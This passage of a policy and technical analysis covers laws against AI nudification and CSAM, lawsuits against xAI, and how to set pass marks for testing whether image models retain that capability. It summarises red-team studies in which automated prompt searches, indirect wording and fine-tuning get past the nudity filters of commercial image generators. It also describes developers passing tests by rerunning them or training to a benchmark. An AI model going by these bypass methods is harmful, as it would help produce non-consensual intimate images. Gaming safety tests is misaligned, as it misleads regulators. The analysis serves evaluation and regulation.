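In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional, although he regards nudification apps as harmful. He compares it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 under strict scrutiny. That law applied only to people who shared images intentionally and without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including for medicine, journalism and education. The nudification law, House File 1606,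 applies regardless of intent or consent. Masnick suggests that a law aimed only at AI-generated CSAM might have survived.

xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. CSAM and obscenity have no First Amendment protection, and xAI itself says it made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. Minnesota's best argument is that the company's few examples of harmless pictures can't outweigh this unprotected material. If the court agrees, the law could survive and xAI would have to contest particular applications later.

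xAI also argues that narrower laws already exist, including the federal Take It Down Act, which targets the publication of intimate images without consent. Minnesota replies that such laws operate too late. Someone has to discover an image before asking a website to remove it, and more than half of victims don't know who made theirs. The state places the harm at the moment of creation, when the software first shows the picture to the user.

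Minnesota argues that the burden on xAI is small because the company has said it can selectively disable the feature. That reasoning fits a hosted product, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't disable a feature for users in one state. It would have to change the weights for everyone or withhold them, which would burden far more lawful speech. A ruling in Minnesota's favour that relied on xAI's controls might therefore not settle whether the law can apply to open models.

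By August, the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's challenge (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### The allegations in Doe v. xAI

A survivor of childhood sexual abuse, known in court as Jane Doe 1, sued xAI in a federal court in California on 26 August 2026. Offenders have circulated images of her abuse online since the early 2000s. She proposes to represent a class of thousands of victims. Her claims about what went into Grok and what it produced need different evidence, and both remain allegations.

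The complaint alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse. It bases this partly on Grok's terms of service, which treat posts on X as training material, and argues that xAI therefore probably also took in any CSAM that people had posted there, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*. It also alleges that xAI trained on Grok's own outputs, which could create a cycle in which one abusive image helps produce others, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026).

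The complaint alleges that Grok generated new sexual images of the plaintiff, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated material depicting her (The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026)). It also alleges that xAI designed Grok to alter photographs of identifiable people into sexual content and published the results on X.

Proving what Grok produced wouldn't by itself prove the claim about training, because a user could have uploaded an old photograph and asked Grok to change it. The complaint states that digital fingerprints of known abuse files have turned up in Grok deepfakes. A fingerprint that matches because an image closely resembles a known file could mean either that a user edited the file or that the model memorised it. To tell which happened, her lawyers would need xAI's training records or many outputs produced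 without an uploaded picture.

The complaint also contains an argument for removing the capability. It says that Grok's filter looks for clear intent in the wording of a request, so indirect language can evade it. It concludes that some abusive images are inevitable as long as the model can make them. The experiments on erased image models support the point about wording. But the conclusion doesn't justify any particular method of removal, since most edits to the weights also left something a determined user could recover.

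Jane Doe 1 seeks damages under Masha's Law, which provides at least $150,000 per violation to victims of federal child pornography offences. She also wants the court to order xAI to destroy illegal material it holds and to prevent further harm from Grok. Destroying stored images is a much smaller remedy than destroying a model trained on them. If the claim about training succeeds, the court may have to decide whether deleting the files is enough.

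Musk said in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI has since sued a user whom it accuses of using Grok for criminal purposes. Its parent company, SpaceX, has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, including those from claims over Grok's images.

An earlier class action, brought against xAI by three Tennessee teenagers, raises similar issues about open weights. In July 2026 their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. According to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs allege that Stability trained open-weight models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other people then built nudification apps on them. If a court accepts that theory, a developer could be liable for an app it neither made nor hosted, and would have a strong reason to clean its training data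 before releasing a model.

### The NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal

The proposed US NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. Members of both houses of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025. Under that version, a person who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica could be liable, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and parody. Online platforms could protect themselves from liability by removing replicas after a complaint.

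The bill would also cover some software, but only products or services that are made or marketed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people, or that have little other commercial use. Pellam's general image model has many other uses, so the bill would give Pellam almost no reason to remove Marlowe from it. The bill would much more clearly cover a LoRA adaptor trained only to draw Marlowe, a small file that can restore the likeness after it has been removed from the model.

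Denmark's government proposed a different approach in 2025, an amendment to the country's copyright law that would forbid publicly sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. The amendment would protect ordinary people as well as performers until 50 years after their death, and would generally allow satire and parody.

The proposed Danish rule applies only when a fake is published. A stranger who posted a fake of Marlowe would break it, and she could demand the fake's removal and seek compensation. He wouldn't break it by making the fake and keeping it on his own computer, though other laws might apply. The draft doesn't cover a model's ability to depict her, or make the developer responsible merely for supplying the model. If harm begins with creation, as Minnesota argues, this kind of rule isn't enough on its own.

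### Sora's consent controls

OpenAI faced a dispute over the use of people's likenesses after it launched Sora, an app for generating and sharing videos, in September 2025. A feature called cameo let users record their face and voice, decide who could put them in videos, and withdraw permission later. OpenAI aimed to block videos of living public figures who hadn't agreed, but allowed videos of historical figures.

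Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful. In October OpenAI paused depictions of him and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block their likenesses. After the actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora had reproduced his voice and appearance without his consent, the company said it had strengthened its guardrails. These announcements concerned permissions and blocking, and OpenAI did not promise in any of them to remove anyone from the model's weights.

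Blocking unauthorised requests suited Cameo better than removing the capability would have. Cameo depended on the model's ability to reproduce a face and voice from a recording, which many users wanted. Removing that ability would have prevented even consenting people from appearing. A permission system can allow only the likenesses of people who have consented and block them if those people withdraw consent, which an edit to the weights can't do. But Cranston's experience shows that such a system protects people only if its filters catch unauthorised requests.

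In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. Because it had never published the model's weights, it could withdraw the capability from the public by ending access to the service.

### Which rules give a reason to remove a capability

| Rule | Main test for liability | Does consent matter? | What safeguards achieve | Reason to change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota law | The service lets a user nudify someone | No exception in the text | Fewer violations, but no defence | Strong if filters leak or users hold the weights |
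| EU ban | The system foreseeably produces intimate images and lacks adequate safeguards | Yes | A defence, if good enough | Mainly for open models |
| NO FAKES Act, 2025 version | Publishing a replica, or supplying a tool made mainly for replicas | Yes | Little needed for a general model | Almost none for a general model |
| Danish proposal, 2025 | Making an imitation available to the public | Yes | Little direct effect on a developer's liability | None directly |

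The Minnesota law creates the strongest incentive because every failure can cost money. A developer that hosts its model could comply with filters alone if they never failed. Because filters do fail, reducing what the model can draw would lower the number of violations, and Pellam might use both methods. But Pellam would get no credit under the law for trying, even if it used the best available method and paid for outside tests.

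The training claim in Doe v. xAI gives developers a reason to screen their data before training, because if xAI did train on abuse images, a filter on Grok's outputs wouldn't undo that. The claim about outputs gives them a reason to adopt anything that reliably prevents such images, including a filter.

Minnesota's lack of a safeguards defence could discourage open-weight developers from releasing models more than it encourages them to remove capabilities. Pellam can't show that nobody will ever get a forbidden picture from its edited model. If a court decides that publishing weights counts as allowing a user to download a nudification tool, keeping the model hosted may be Pellam's only way to limit its legal exposure.

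## What a standard for residual capability would have to specify

Minnesota's law allows no failures, while the EU ban allows an unspecified number. Neither gives Pellam's engineers a test to run and a score to reach. A standard would have to specify both, precisely enough that two competent laboratories testing the same model would reach the same verdict. Researchers' results are not yet that consistent, as the conflicting scores for ESD-u showed.

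### The terms of a pass mark

Pellam's target might be "a realistic picture exposing the intimate parts of a person whom the user has identified by name, description or photograph". The standard would also have to specify the languages testers must use. Lizzo and Heck still list removal across languages as an open problem for language models, and an image model that refuses a request in English may produce the image when asked in Swedish.

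The standard must also specify what access the tester has. Someone who types prompts into Pellam's website tests the model and its filters together, and can't tell whether the model or the filters prevented a picture. To measure the model alone, the tester must be able to switch the filters off.

For prompting, the standard would have to specify how many prompts the tester tries, how many pictures the tester generates from each, and whether the tester may learn from refusals. The probes by Lu and others showed how much difference that effort makes. For fine-tuning, it would have to limit the number of training pictures and the computing time. The tester should be free to try several training settings, because a badly chosen one can make a weak defence look strong. Some of the fine-tuning should use harmless pictures, since ordinary customers will also fine-tune on them.

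The right comparison model depends on what the regulator wants to know. Comparing Pellam's edited model with the unedited one shows what the edit achieved, while comparing the edited model with a rival's shows whether the release gives misusers any new capability. If the dispute is about particular photographs, the only suitable comparison is with a model retrained without them.

A limit on failures is meaningless without a limit on damage to the model's other capabilities, because a model that draws only grey squares never fails. To measure that damage, Pellam's test would have to include pictures of other actors, swimwear and medical subjects. It would also have to specify a date or an event that triggers a new test.

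The table compares the main cases on these terms.

| Case | Target | Effort considered | Pass mark | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 release tests | NCII and CSAM | About 3,800 hostile prompts, some with uploaded pictures | None published | Absolute failure rate, fine-tuning budget, tolerated damage, retesting |
| gpt-oss release tests | Serious help with biological threats or cyberattacks | Fine-tuning by experts with millions of dollars | Below "High" in OpenAI's framework | How separate scores add up to "High", tolerated damage, retesting |
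| EU ban | Intimate images without consent, and CSAM | Foreseeable circumvention without "significant technical modification" | Safeguards that prevent or sufficiently reduce the output | Failure rate, which modifications are significant, tolerated damage |
| British testing defence | CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII | Whatever ministers authorise | None | Failure rate, fine-tuning budget, consequence of failing |
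| Gaussian probing | Adaptors trained on CSAM | Access to the adaptor and base model, with no prompts | A classifier's cut-off | Tolerated false alarms, any test for base models |
| Munich order against OpenAI | Nine song lyrics | Simple prompts | No reproduction in the model or its outputs | How much text counts, how hard to look before calling a lyric absent |
| European Data Protection Board opinion | Personal data in a model | Means that people are reasonably likely to use | "Insignificant" likelihood of extraction | A number for "insignificant" |
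| Minnesota law | Realistic nudified pictures of identifiable people | Use that needs no technical skill | No failures | Pictures made from text alone, published weights, tolerated damage |

OpenAI's gpt-oss study comes closest to a complete specification because it gives the attacker's resources and the comparison models as well as the target. None of the eight sets a limit on how much removal may damage a model's other abilities. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid such damage, but avoiding a large fine may matter much more to them than keeping customers who want life drawing or medical pictures.

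### What a clean test can show

Let *p* be the chance that one request produces a forbidden picture. If requests are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 1,000 trials produce no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, as many as 30,000 of ten million similar requests could succeed. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials with no successes. A person who looked at each picture for five seconds would need roughly 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work.

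A rule of "no failures in 1,000 trials" would reject many models whose failure rate is below the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a third of the 0.3 per cent limit, would fail at least once in 1,000 trials 63 per cent of the time. A larger test that permits some failures works better. With 10,000 trials and up to 20 failures allowed, that model almost always passes, while a model with a true rate of 0.3 per cent passes less than 4 per cent of the time.

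A developer can also easily pass the smaller test by repeating it. A model with a true rate of 0.3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean run of 1,000 trials. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one clean run is about 64 per cent, and the developer can publish only that run. The standard would therefore have to fix the number of trials in advance and require the developer to report every run.

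Misusers can repeat themselves as well. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 46 per cent, rising to about 94 per cent if each attempt has a 13 per cent chance.

Real attempts are only partly independent. If 3 per cent of prompts always work and the rest never do, someone who tries 20 different prompts has a 46 per cent chance of at least one success, the same as with independent attempts, but repeating one prompt 20 times leaves the chance at 3 per cent. Once someone posts a prompt that works, everyone who copies it succeeds on the first try.

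### Red-team results for OpenAI and Google

Success rates of 3 and 13 per cent are close to what testers have found in leading commercial products. In *RISE*, a September 2026 report from the company White Circle, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues describe an automated search for prompts that would make hosted image generators produce female nudity, which their makers forbid. The products included OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. All three filter prompts and finished pictures, and their makers have also trained the models to avoid forbidden content.

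The testers requested three pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one was explicit. An AI model classified the pictures, and people then checked the results. The last column assumes 20 independent prompts, each succeeding at the confirmed rate.

| Product | Prompts that succeeded, AI judge (%) | Prompts that succeeded, confirmed by people (%) | Chance of success in 20 prompts (%) |
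|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 94 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 86 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 49 |

These rates are per prompt, and each prompt produces three pictures, so 20 prompts produce 60 pictures. If the three pictures succeed or fail independently, the rate per picture is about 1.1 per cent for GPT-Image-2 and 4.7 per cent for DALL·E 3. The chance of at least one success in 20 pictures would then be 20 per cent for GPT-Image-2 and 61 per cent for DALL·E 3. If a standard did not define "attempt", the word could mean either a prompt or a picture.

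The rates also reflect what a skilled and persistent attacker could achieve, because they come from a second stage of testing that concentrated on what had already worked. In the first stage, the confirmed rates were 5.2 per cent for DALL·E 3, 5.7 per cent for Nano Banana 2 and 1.5 per cent for GPT-Image-2. The second stage used only about 500 prompts per product, so GPT-Image-2's 3.3 per cent is roughly 16 successful prompts.

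The figures also do not show how often these products would undress Marlowe, because the test used written requests for nudity, not uploaded photographs. Results for one kind of content are also a poor guide to results for another. For pictures of self-injury, the estimated success rate was 47 per cent on Nano Banana 2, 11 per cent on GPT-Image-2 and 0.9 per cent on DALL·E 3, which did worst on nudity. Part of the difference may arise because the testers used a different language model to write the self-injury prompts for DALL·E 3. Even so, a single safety score averaged over every category would hide large differences between categories.

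A standard would also have to specify which settings to test. OpenAI lets API customers choose between two levels of moderation, and Kharlapenko and colleagues used the stricter default for the figures above. They describe the other level as much more permissive. A product could therefore pass on its default setting but fail on one that any paying customer can select.

### When testers ask easier questions than misusers

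Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried three older, published attack methods on DALL·E 3, and human reviewers confirmed no successes. An auditor who relied on those methods could have reported that no attack succeeded and calculated a low upper limit on the success rate, even though a better attack succeeded with 13 per cent of its prompts.

The formula is correct, but its limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, and misusers can send other kinds. If Pellam tests 1,000 direct requests and sees no failures, the rate for direct requests is probably below 0.3 per cent. But suppose a tenth of hostile requests are indirect, and 5 per cent of those succeed. The rate across all hostile requests is then at least 0.5 per cent, or 50,000 successes in ten million. Testing more direct requests would narrow the estimate for direct requests but would not detect the failures on indirect ones.

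A developer can also make a rate look small by counting harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is hostile and 3.3 per cent of hostile requests succeed, the rate over all requests is about one in 300,000. That figure helps estimate how many abusive pictures a service will produce, but it does not measure how well the safeguards resist someone trying to make one.

A standard should state whose requests the sample represents. A company that hosts its model can draw on its logs of blocked and reported requests, though these omit attacks that nobody noticed. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such logs. It could first offer the model as a hosted service, one form of the staged release that Casper and colleagues discuss, and study what people ask for. But the most determined misusers might wait for the weights, and their requests would then be missing from the sample.

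### Who decides what counts as a failure

Some automatic judges miss most explicit images. NudeNet, a detector that researchers have often used to score attacks on image models, found only 5 per cent of the Nano Banana 2 pictures that people considered explicit, and 24 per cent of those from GPT-Image-2. These pictures had already passed the companies' own filters, so they were probably unusually hard for another detector to catch.

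A detector that misses failures weakens any limit calculated from a test with zero detections. If it finds only a share *r* of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*rn*), where *n* is the number of pictures tested. If a detector catches 5 per cent of failures, zero detections in 1,000 pictures are consistent with a true failure rate of 6 per cent, 20 times the apparent limit of 0.3 per cent.

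Other judges flag too many pictures that aren't explicit. InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images, caught 95 per cent of the explicit pictures from GPT-Image-2, but only a third of the pictures it flagged were explicit. In one of the tests that Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated, an earlier attack succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts (52 per cent) according to NudeNet, while their own, better-calibrated judge counted 3 explicit pictures among 990 (0.3 per cent) in the same run. The rates differ because of both the judge and the unit counted, which was prompts in the first case and pictures in the second.

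Human labellers also disagree. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people label about 1,300 pictures as acceptable, borderline or explicit, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, and between 0.24 and 0.38 for hate, violence, self-injury and suicide on DALL·E 3. Given this disagreement, a regulator can't sensibly enforce a limit of 0.3 per cent until it has decided which borderline pictures count. The labellers were also members of the research team, which a standard for legal use should probably forbid.

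### When a pass expires

According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, researchers told OpenAI in May 2026 about a prompt that produced such images. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. The first fix might have passed a standard that required retesting only the reported prompt.

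Fixed lists of prompts become outdated because, as Kharlapenko and colleagues note, companies often patch the prompts that once worked. A product may then score well on a public list because its maker has blocked those wordings, even though new ones still work. Retests need new prompts, and testers should keep some of them secret.

A new version of a product also needs a new test, even if its safeguards resemble the old ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards built on the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. Evaluators can use the Images 2.0 results to decide where to look for weaknesses in Images 2.5, but not to determine its failure rate.

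For a hosted model, a sensible rule might require retesting after any change to the weights or filters, and whenever someone publishes a much better attack. Retesting an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so the standard for these models needs a larger safety margin from the start.

### What evaluators still can't measure

Casper and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several of them are obstacles to a reliable pass mark.

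Nobody can yet predict a model's capabilities from its training data. Language models sometimes infer things that no single document states, and it is unclear whether dangerous abilities could emerge in practice from filtered data. Pellam therefore can't prove that its model lacks a capability by submitting a list of its training pictures. It has to test the model after training, and if the filter made a mistake, it may have to train the model again.

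Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each example, and that nobody knows whether they therefore need stricter filtering. If they do, a filter that misses 2 per cent of the dangerous documents might be good enough for a small model but too weak for a large one. A standard could accept experiments on small models as supporting evidence, but not in place of a test on the model the developer intends to release.

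Comparing developers is hard too, because model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out and how much computing power the filtering took. Casper and colleagues therefore can't say precisely why filtering worked well in some studies but had little effect in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. A standard could easily fix this problem by requiring those figures.

The number of people harmed is the hardest quantity to estimate, because no one can observe how people use open-weight models on their own computers. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, but the number of these models doesn't show how often anyone uses them. Regulators must therefore largely guess how many people will misuse a model, even though they can measure how easy it would be to misuse.

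These gaps affect the fine-tuning budget most. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a pass mark for open weights has to specify how much fine-tuning the model must withstand, instead of requiring that the capability never return. It might say that after training on 500 nude photographs for ten hours on one consumer graphics card, the model must still fail to undress a person in 99 of 100 attempts. These numbers are invented, and no published study could justify them yet. Until one can, testers could plot how much of the capability returns after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 pictures, so that regulators can see how much training it takes to defeat the safeguard.

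### Standards that exist or are in preparation

Official guidance mostly describes how to organise testing and leaves numerical thresholds to developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024. This voluntary guidance surveys ways to prevent AI-generated CSAM and NCII, including filters on training data, prompts and outputs, but sets no maximum failure rate. In January 2025 NIST issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, also voluntary, which advises developers to plan for misuse, measure the risk and manage it before release.

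The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing technical standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Delays to that work were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. This presumption applies to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not to the practices that Article 5 prohibits. Even if a European standard on image safety were finished, following it would therefore only be evidence that Pellam had complied with the ban on intimate images.

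The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a release condition. Developers who sign it must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and test their models with as much effort as realistic misusers could apply. But they choose the levels themselves. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models and requires assessment of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Pellam's image model would almost certainly fall outside it.

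Academic benchmarks such as WMDP, MUSE and EMMA specify the test more exactly. But researchers built them to measure and compare models and methods, so none sets a score that a regulator could treat as safe enough for release. Lizzo and Heck still list formal guarantees of forgetting as an open problem. A developer can also train a model on a public benchmark until the model's score improves, whether or not the underlying capability has been removed.

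### A fixed threshold or the state of the art

A regulator could set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 1,000 hostile requests, or require safeguards that match the state of the art, as Recital 12 of the EU regulation does.

With a fixed limit, Pellam knows what result it must achieve before it spends money on training. The limit is the same for every company, and careless industry practice can't lower it. Under a flexible test alone, Pellam could pass by using the best method available, even if that method still left too many unsafe pictures. The EU regulation partly guards against this by also requiring a sufficient reduction in forbidden output.

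Defenders of the flexible test can reply that nobody knows the right number. Too strict a limit would keep useful models off the market, and too loose a limit would give companies official permission to stop improving. Writing a new number into law can take years, while attacks change within months. A developer could also work only on passing the official test. The DALL·E 3 results support this objection, since the product would have scored perfectly on a fixed test built from the three older attacks.

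But those results count against freezing the attacks, and a regulator can fix the failure limit without freezing them. It could keep the limit at one in 1,000 and make the test harder by having a technical body update the prompts, judges and fine-tuning methods every six months. Companies would lose some certainty, because a model that passed in January might fail in July, so each pass would need to be recorded with the version of the test. For a hosted model, the regulator could give the company a set period to catch up. An open-weight model would have to meet the version in force when its developer published it.

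The number of failures a standard allows should depend on the harm they cause. A single successful request for a fake nude can do lasting harm to the person depicted, whereas a model that occasionally returns two lines of a song does much less damage. Scientists can estimate how often each failure happens, but deciding how many to accept is a political choice, even when it is part of a technical standard.

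The flexible test is more useful once a model has met the fixed limit. If a cheap new method would cut Pellam's failures from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, it would be hard to defend leaving the model unchanged just because it had passed. A duty to keep up with the state of the art would require the improvement. But Pellam couldn't use that duty alone to decide whether the best method available today is good enough to justify publishing the weights.
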